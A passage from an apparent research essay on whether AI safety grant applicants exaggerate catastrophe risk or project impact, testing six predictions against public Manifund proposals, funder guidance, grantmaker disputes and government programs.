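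Researchers could also have influenced the call's wording. Open Philanthropy drew up its topics with technical advisers, and the field was already using many of the terms. If the same applicants used a term just as often before the call, or use it just as often in their applications to other funders, the call isn't the reason they use it.

### Prediction 5: Newer applicants and larger requests show more exaggeration

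At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, younger applicants and those who requested larger sums used more promotional language. New applicants in AI safety have a further reason to promise a lot, because track record is a main criterion and people without one have to persuade the funder in some other way. They also have less reputation to lose.

The prediction about newcomers is stronger than the one about money. Age and experience with a funder are different things, but both would make an applicant's past work easier to judge. Large AI safety grants, however, get more scrutiny. Open Philanthropy expected to need only written information and a short video call for small technical grants, but larger ones required further discussion of its main concerns. If the risk of exaggerating grows with grant size as fast as the reward does, applicants for large grants won't exaggerate more than applicants for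 small ones.

The prediction is that experienced applicants exaggerate less than newcomers, and that applicants exaggerate more when they request larger sums. To test it, researchers should compare newcomers with past grantees who seek similar sums for similar work, and large requests with small ones from similarly experienced applicants. The prediction is wrong if neither pattern appears, and half right if only one does.

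### Prediction 6: The wording carries over into papers

Promotional words followed similar trends in NIH applications and in papers from NIH projects, perhaps because scientists reuse their descriptions. AI safety researchers often publish within months, so it might be easier to match sentences in their applications with sentences in the resulting papers.

When applicants turn a grant proposal into a paper, they will probably keep claims about impact more often than claims about danger. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference may not share the funder's fear of catastrophe, so an applicant who wrote about human extinction in the proposal might write about "reliability" in the paper. The promise that a method will work on much more powerful systems suits both audiences.

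If researchers reuse an application's wording in the resulting paper, as predicted, the paper should resemble that application more than it resembles their other applications on similar topics.

### The case that alarm pays everywhere

These predictions may assume that funders are more detached than they are. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a September 2026 call for people to start AI safety initiatives, opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI." A section of the Astralis Foundation's call is headed "The window is closing". Applicants who read these might reasonably conclude that a calm proposal would look complacent to funders.

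Alarm could be especially effective with new donors. Stan describes a wave of AI safety money that depends on AI companies' stock market listings, and Chen lists employees of those companies among the field's funders. Some of these donors may still be deciding whether AI is more urgent than malaria or climate change, and for them the size of the danger does affect which applicants win.

But alarm doesn't help every project. If a catastrophe is likely within two years, a four-year research program is nearly worthless, so applicants with slow projects have a reason to describe the danger as serious but not imminent. If alarm helps with every funder, applicants should state higher risks to all of them, even moderate ones, than they state anonymously. If applicants instead bunch around each funder's view, the most worried will state lower risks to moderate funders than they do anonymously.

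### The case that candor removes the effect

Others would argue that AI safety funders already discourage exaggeration by asking about failure modes, rewarding transparent reasoning and funding projects that will probably fail. The field is also small, and many researchers discuss their views on AI risk in public, so applicants risk embarrassment if their applications contradict their public statements. In the costly-talk model, all of this increases the penalty for exaggerating. If the penalty is large enough, applications should match private beliefs about both danger and impact.

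This is a good reason to expect less exaggeration than at the NIH, though probably still some. An applicant who knows that a funder wants to see weaknesses can admit a minor one to seem candid and leave out a fatal one, as people do in job interviews. Applicants who get no feedback may also keep overselling because they wrongly believe it works.

### Where the comparison with biomedicine is weakest

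The biggest difference between medical and AI safety applicants is what they need to establish. Nobody doubts that kidney failure exists, and doctors can count the cases. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is still a research question, and Coefficient Giving's governance call invited studies of it. A high estimate in such an application may be the claim the applicant wants to test rather than an attempt to frighten the reader, and counting words can't show which it is.

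The share of promotional words is also harder to measure reliably in short applications than in full NIH proposals, which run to thousands of words. If promotional words make up 1% of a 300-word expression of interest, there are only three of them, and one more or less changes the share by a third. Such words cluster at the beginning and end of proposals, so a very short application might have a higher share even if its author exaggerates no more than anyone else.

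Many AI safety grants may not begin with an open competition. Coefficient Giving closed its governance call partly so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps, and evaluators at Lightcone Commons can recommend organizations that never applied. In those cases, people may make their strongest claims in conversations, public posts and earlier work. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, could help researchers find grantees, but to test most of the predictions they would also need to see rejected applications and know what the applicants privately believed.

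## What AI safety applications and applicants show so far

There appears to be no systematic text analysis of AI safety grant applications. The closest is *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, which forecasts what the projects in 18 public proposals open on July 31, 2026 would achieve, but does not examine how the applicants write. The other evidence consists of public proposals, applicants' complaints and grantmakers' advice, which can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

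### One page of pitches

In February 2026, Manifund's *Global catastrophic risks* page listed 20 projects, most with a one-line pitch and the sum raised. Eighteen were tagged as AI safety or AI governance. None of their titles or pitches included a probability of catastrophe, though a single line leaves little room for one.

Five of them mentioned catastrophe or society-wide harm from AI. They were a program for German talent, a plan to protect AI models from theft, a report on "emergent depopulation", a campaign against the race to superintelligence, and a film called "Paper Clip Apocalypse". Together these five had raised about $5,800, compared with about $926,000 for the other 13.

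This doesn't show that donors dislike alarm. Three of the 13 projects account for $820,000 of their total, and one of the three is called "AI Crisis Convening". Counting "crisis" as an alarming word would raise the alarming group's total from $5,800 to about $106,000.

Manifund also gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who choose projects to support. Its page *Where regrantors give* lists their grants and some of their reasons. Two regrantors gave $100,000 to a feature film meant as a cautionary tale about people gradually losing power to AI, so a frightening theme doesn't rule out funding. For the eight projects that received the most from regrantors in the 2025 cycle, the page shows the opening lines of 19 explanations. In these lines, the regrantors mostly praise the team or its earlier work, and none argues that a catastrophe is likely or near, so they apparently need persuading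 about the project more than about the danger.

### Six full proposals

Six longer proposals on Manifund, which are not a random sample, show how applicants connect the danger from AI to their own work. Two seek funding for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, and Transluce, which builds software for examining how AI models behave. In *Evitable*, Krueger asks donors to support a public campaign to stop or slow AI development. In *Precautionary AGI Governance*, Brensing (2026) proposes limited legal personhood for AI systems, so that someone is accountable for what they do. In *Runtime Governance for Advanced AI Systems*, Bentancour Garin proposes building software that controls AI systems while they operate. *Analyzing Media Discourses on AI Risks* proposes to study how English-language media portray the danger.

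| Proposal | Sought on Manifund | Known to have been raised | Danger | How the project would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $3.25 million | $365,000 | Coups carried out with AI, AI takeover | AI companies and governments adopt its ideas |
| Krueger | $1.5 million | About $5,000 | "Societal-scale risks" from a "reckless race" | Public pressure stops or slows AI |
| Transluce | $2 million | $40,000 | Deception, manipulation, harm to mental health and children | Public tools expose bad behavior before release |
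| Brensing | $10,000 | $5,000 | AI decisions for which no human is accountable | A parent company under human control can dissolve the AI's company |
| Bentancour Garin | $200,000 | $0 | "Serious risks" while AI systems operate | Software monitors AI systems and blocks unauthorized actions |
| *Analyzing Media Discourses on AI Risks* | $26,980 | Unknown | Existential and catastrophic risks, as a subject of media coverage | Better knowledge helps people communicate and govern the risks |

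None of the six applicants gives a probability of catastrophe. Five assert some danger from AI, and the media researcher mainly treats the danger as something to study. In February 2026, though, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%. Applicants may leave such estimates out because Manifund's form doesn't ask for them, or because donors already take the danger seriously.

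The applicants write much more about what their projects would achieve, sometimes very confidently. Forethought writes that activities such as fellowships and events will "make sure that our ideas lead to real changes in AI development". *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* estimates a 21% chance that, by the end of 2028, two official policy documents will cite Forethought's new research as a basis for action if a donor gives Forethought all the money it seeks, and a 12% chance if the donor gives nothing.

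The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an AI company could adopt Forethought's ideas without any official document citing them. Forethought also says that one of the main ways it could fail is by not getting others to act on its ideas. And the person who wrote the post works for the company that made the AI software used for the forecasts. But the method could still be useful, because if applicants and independent forecasters estimated the chance of the same outcome, the results would show whether applicants are overconfident.

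Manifund also asks applicants how their projects are most likely to fail. Krueger warns that the campaign could polarize the public or damage the AI safety community's reputation, and promises to avoid "hyperbolic rhetoric". Brensing reports that senior safety researchers fear legal personhood would make a misaligned system harder to shut down. Brensing also states, under the heading "What I am not claiming", that the framework is not necessarily the right answer.

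Other applicants use the question about failure to promote their projects, though any of their answers may be sincere. Transluce expects most failures to look like moderate success that doesn't change enough. Bentancour Garin writes that even a failed project would produce informative negative results. The media researcher thinks failure would probably come from too little funding.

Applicants can also exaggerate how badly they need money. Apart Research, which trains AI safety researchers, headed an appeal with a warning that its funding would end in June 2025. It raised $135,000 through Manifund and was seeking money again in July 2026. The warning may have been accurate, since the donations could have kept Apart Research running. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* concluded that AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, did not need the donation under consideration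 to survive, because Coefficient Giving and wealthy individuals already supported it.

### What applicants and grantmakers describe

Application forms can encourage applicants to exaggerate their impact. One researcher has written about applying to three funders. The Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants asked what impact the project would have on the world, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked how the applicant's organization planned to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The researcher usually proposed narrow projects, such as testing vegans for nutritional deficiencies, but felt an urge to claim far more impact than they expected, and with far more certainty than they had.

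The same researcher once added an ambitious expansion to a proposal for a review of stimulant research, then removed it after realizing they didn't want to do the extra work. This is a direct account of the pressure to inflate proposals, though from someone who says they resisted it.

The researcher later won a grant for a project whose stated purpose was to improve how people in the community reason. The application didn't explain how that would reduce the risk of extinction, so the grand story was unnecessary, at least that time. But the researcher felt able to leave it out only because they knew how the judges thought and expected them to ask follow-up questions. A newcomer with an equally good project might have exaggerated or not applied.

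People who replied to the researcher disagreed about whether a better form would help. A former grantmaker at a large foundation thought such questions reward people who are good at bluffing. Another reader argued that every funder wants the most impact for its money, so the pressure would remain whatever the form asked. One proposed remedy was to ask applicants for a poor, a typical and an exceptionally good outcome, so that they could describe their highest hopes without presenting them as a forecast.

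Some funders encourage applicants to give a strong account of impact. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines*, one of the most common failings of otherwise well-written proposals is that reviewers can't see why the project would matter to society. An applicant could respond by explaining the project better or by promising more.

Grantmakers also warn against salesmanship. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports community projects, asks applicants to describe their proposal's strengths and weaknesses honestly instead of trying to sell it. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the Long-Term Future Fund discourages people from tailoring applications to the kinds of project it ranks highest. It doesn't expect tailoring to improve their chances, though it could be wrong about its own decisions.

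Its managers look beyond the text of applications, which makes it harder to win a grant with wording alone. *Select examples of adverse selection* lists reasons one of them turned down applications that sounded promising. Perhaps the most common was that the applicant's previous grant had produced mediocre results. In other cases, another funder doubted the applicant's competence, or the manager found evidence of problems with the applicant's integrity.

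In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund also published examples of applications it narrowly accepted or rejected. Wording is most likely to matter in such close cases, but the fund fictionalized the examples to protect the applicants, so researchers can't use them to study wording.

### The accusation that alarm pays

The suspicion that researchers exaggerate AI's dangers for money may attract more interest now that the field's risk estimates are widely known. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading researchers debate the odds of human extinction. Some of those researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher.

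*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution that would look for signs of AI escaping human control. It warns that donors' assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk could shape what the institution monitors and how it frames its findings, but it doesn't claim that this has happened to any particular grantee. It still recommends philanthropy as the main source of funding, because the institution would otherwise risk depending on the companies it monitors.

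One reply to the charge that people entered AI safety to get rich is that they could often earn more elsewhere. Transluce says it regularly competes with top AI companies for staff. The reply is reasonable, but sincere people who need to pay their colleagues could still exaggerate.

Another reply is that some funders pay for skepticism. IHS's *Debating AI Existential Risk* invites scholars to apply for funding to examine whether the social, political and economic mechanisms behind AI risk are realistic. Scholars who doubt the danger can therefore apply, although one program doesn't show that comparable funding is available to skeptics.

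The six public proposals don't support the simplest form of the accusation, that applicants win money by predicting doom. Krueger's is the most alarming and had raised about $5,000 with a month left, while Forethought raised $365,000 with much calmer language. But Forethought had an established team, more than 20 published papers and endorsements from Coefficient Giving and Longview, another philanthropic organization, while Krueger was starting a new nonprofit.

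A subtler form of the accusation could still be true. If donors choose people who already believe the danger is great, the field will sound more alarmed even if every applicant is honest.

### The complaint that moderation pays

Others suspect that people play down the risk instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, apparently thinks that many people who call the outcome uncertain are partly worried about what they can say in polite company. Some people who work with AI safety organizations complain that grantees of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, play down extinction to gain influence and allies. One thinks that leaders deliberately de-emphasize their main goals. Another suspects that people gradually come to believe whatever suits their funding, and that those who disagree leave.

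A grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team attributes their disagreement with Yudkowsky mostly to how confident anyone can be about technologies that don't yet exist, and has rejected the idea that it is mainly social. Since 2010, the grantmaker's own reasoning has led them to think that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though they are less certain after giving weight to other people's views. They also want people who expect the worst to argue loudly for that view.

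The grantmaker says that Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it on fundamental points, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe, and that several grantees regularly criticize AI companies. A colleague collected examples of critical statements to support the second claim, but the list was not a systematic sample and mistakenly included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Even an accurate list would not show how many grantees had kept quiet.

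There is clearer evidence that a donor's preferences can influence political framing. The same grantmaker confirmed that Good Ventures, the organization's largest donor, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. A critic called this a strong disincentive to work with the political right. The grantmaker replied that other donors would fund such work and that good projects were scarcer than money. The two disagree about the size of the effect, and neither has compared what applicants wrote before and after learning of the donor's view.

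Researchers may also choose milder language to reach more people. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews mostly peer-reviewed research and finds that AI safety covers many risks besides extinction. It argues for presenting the field as part of ordinary technological safety, which could bring in more people. An applicant who follows this advice might sound more moderate without hiding anything.

Ryan Kidd's choices as a Manifund regrantor don't fit either complaint well. He gave $5,000 each to Forethought, Krueger and Brensing, and $10,000 to Transluce, though these applicants describe the danger in very different terms. At least for small grants, a donor can evidently support both an alarming campaign and a technical project that barely mentions catastrophe.

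### Government programs

Government grants could show whether applicants describe AI risk more moderately when the money is public. The UK AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grants from its £27 million Alignment Project, which includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications, so about 7% succeeded.

The institute's staff helped the 101 shortlisted applicants refine their theories of change, plans and budgets before submitting full proposals, so a winning proposal might contain reasoning or vocabulary that came from the funder. Anyone studying these grants would need the first versions as well as the final ones.

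No one appears to have published a comparison of grantees' abstracts from this program with philanthropic proposals, but the funders themselves use different language. In its suggestions for another line of research, the UK AI Security Institute refers to "systemic AI risks" and proposes methods from climate science, epidemiology and finance, whereas Manifund files many AI projects under "global catastrophic risks". If applicants copy these terms, they will sound more moderate in government applications than in philanthropic ones, even if their beliefs are the same.

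US federal funding notices may give applicants less AI-specific language to copy. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) searched these notices for AI terms and checked the matches by hand. Only nine programs in its data had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. The study covers AI spending in general, not safety research, and examines notices rather than applications. But researchers could use the same method on proposals if agencies released them.

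### How the predictions have fared

None of the six predictions has had a proper test. The first has some support, while the evidence on the others is mixed or missing.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Applicants exaggerate impact more than danger | An applicant describes pressure to inflate impact, and donors' published reasons concern projects and teams | Weak support |
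| 2. Stated views bunch around the funder's | People complain of pressure to sound moderate, but a major funder says it supports many who disagree with it | Untested |
| 3. Applicants stress different dangers to different funders | No public pair of applications from the same team to different funders | Untested |
| 4. Wording follows the call | Forms influence what applicants promise, but nobody has tracked particular terms | Untested |
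| 5. Newer applicants and larger requests show more exaggeration | The six proposals show no clear pattern | Untested |
| 6. The wording carries over into papers | Nobody has matched applications with later papers | Untested |

Brensing's applications could be a small test of the third prediction. Brensing sought $10,000 on Manifund for legal advice, travel and a website while also applying to the Long-Term Future Fund for $33,000 toward living and operating costs. Only the Manifund proposal is public, so the test would need Brensing's permission.

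Brensing is a counterexample to the fifth prediction, as a newcomer to AI safety funding who asked for little and openly limited the proposal's claims. Krueger's new nonprofit has the most ambitious aim of the six, but Forethought, an established applicant that asked for the most money, makes one of the most confident promises. Nobody knows which of these applicants claimed more than they believed.

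Brensing had also posted a paper on the legal framework before asking Manifund for money. Any similar wording in the application might therefore have been taken from the paper, so a test of the sixth prediction would have to check which text came first.
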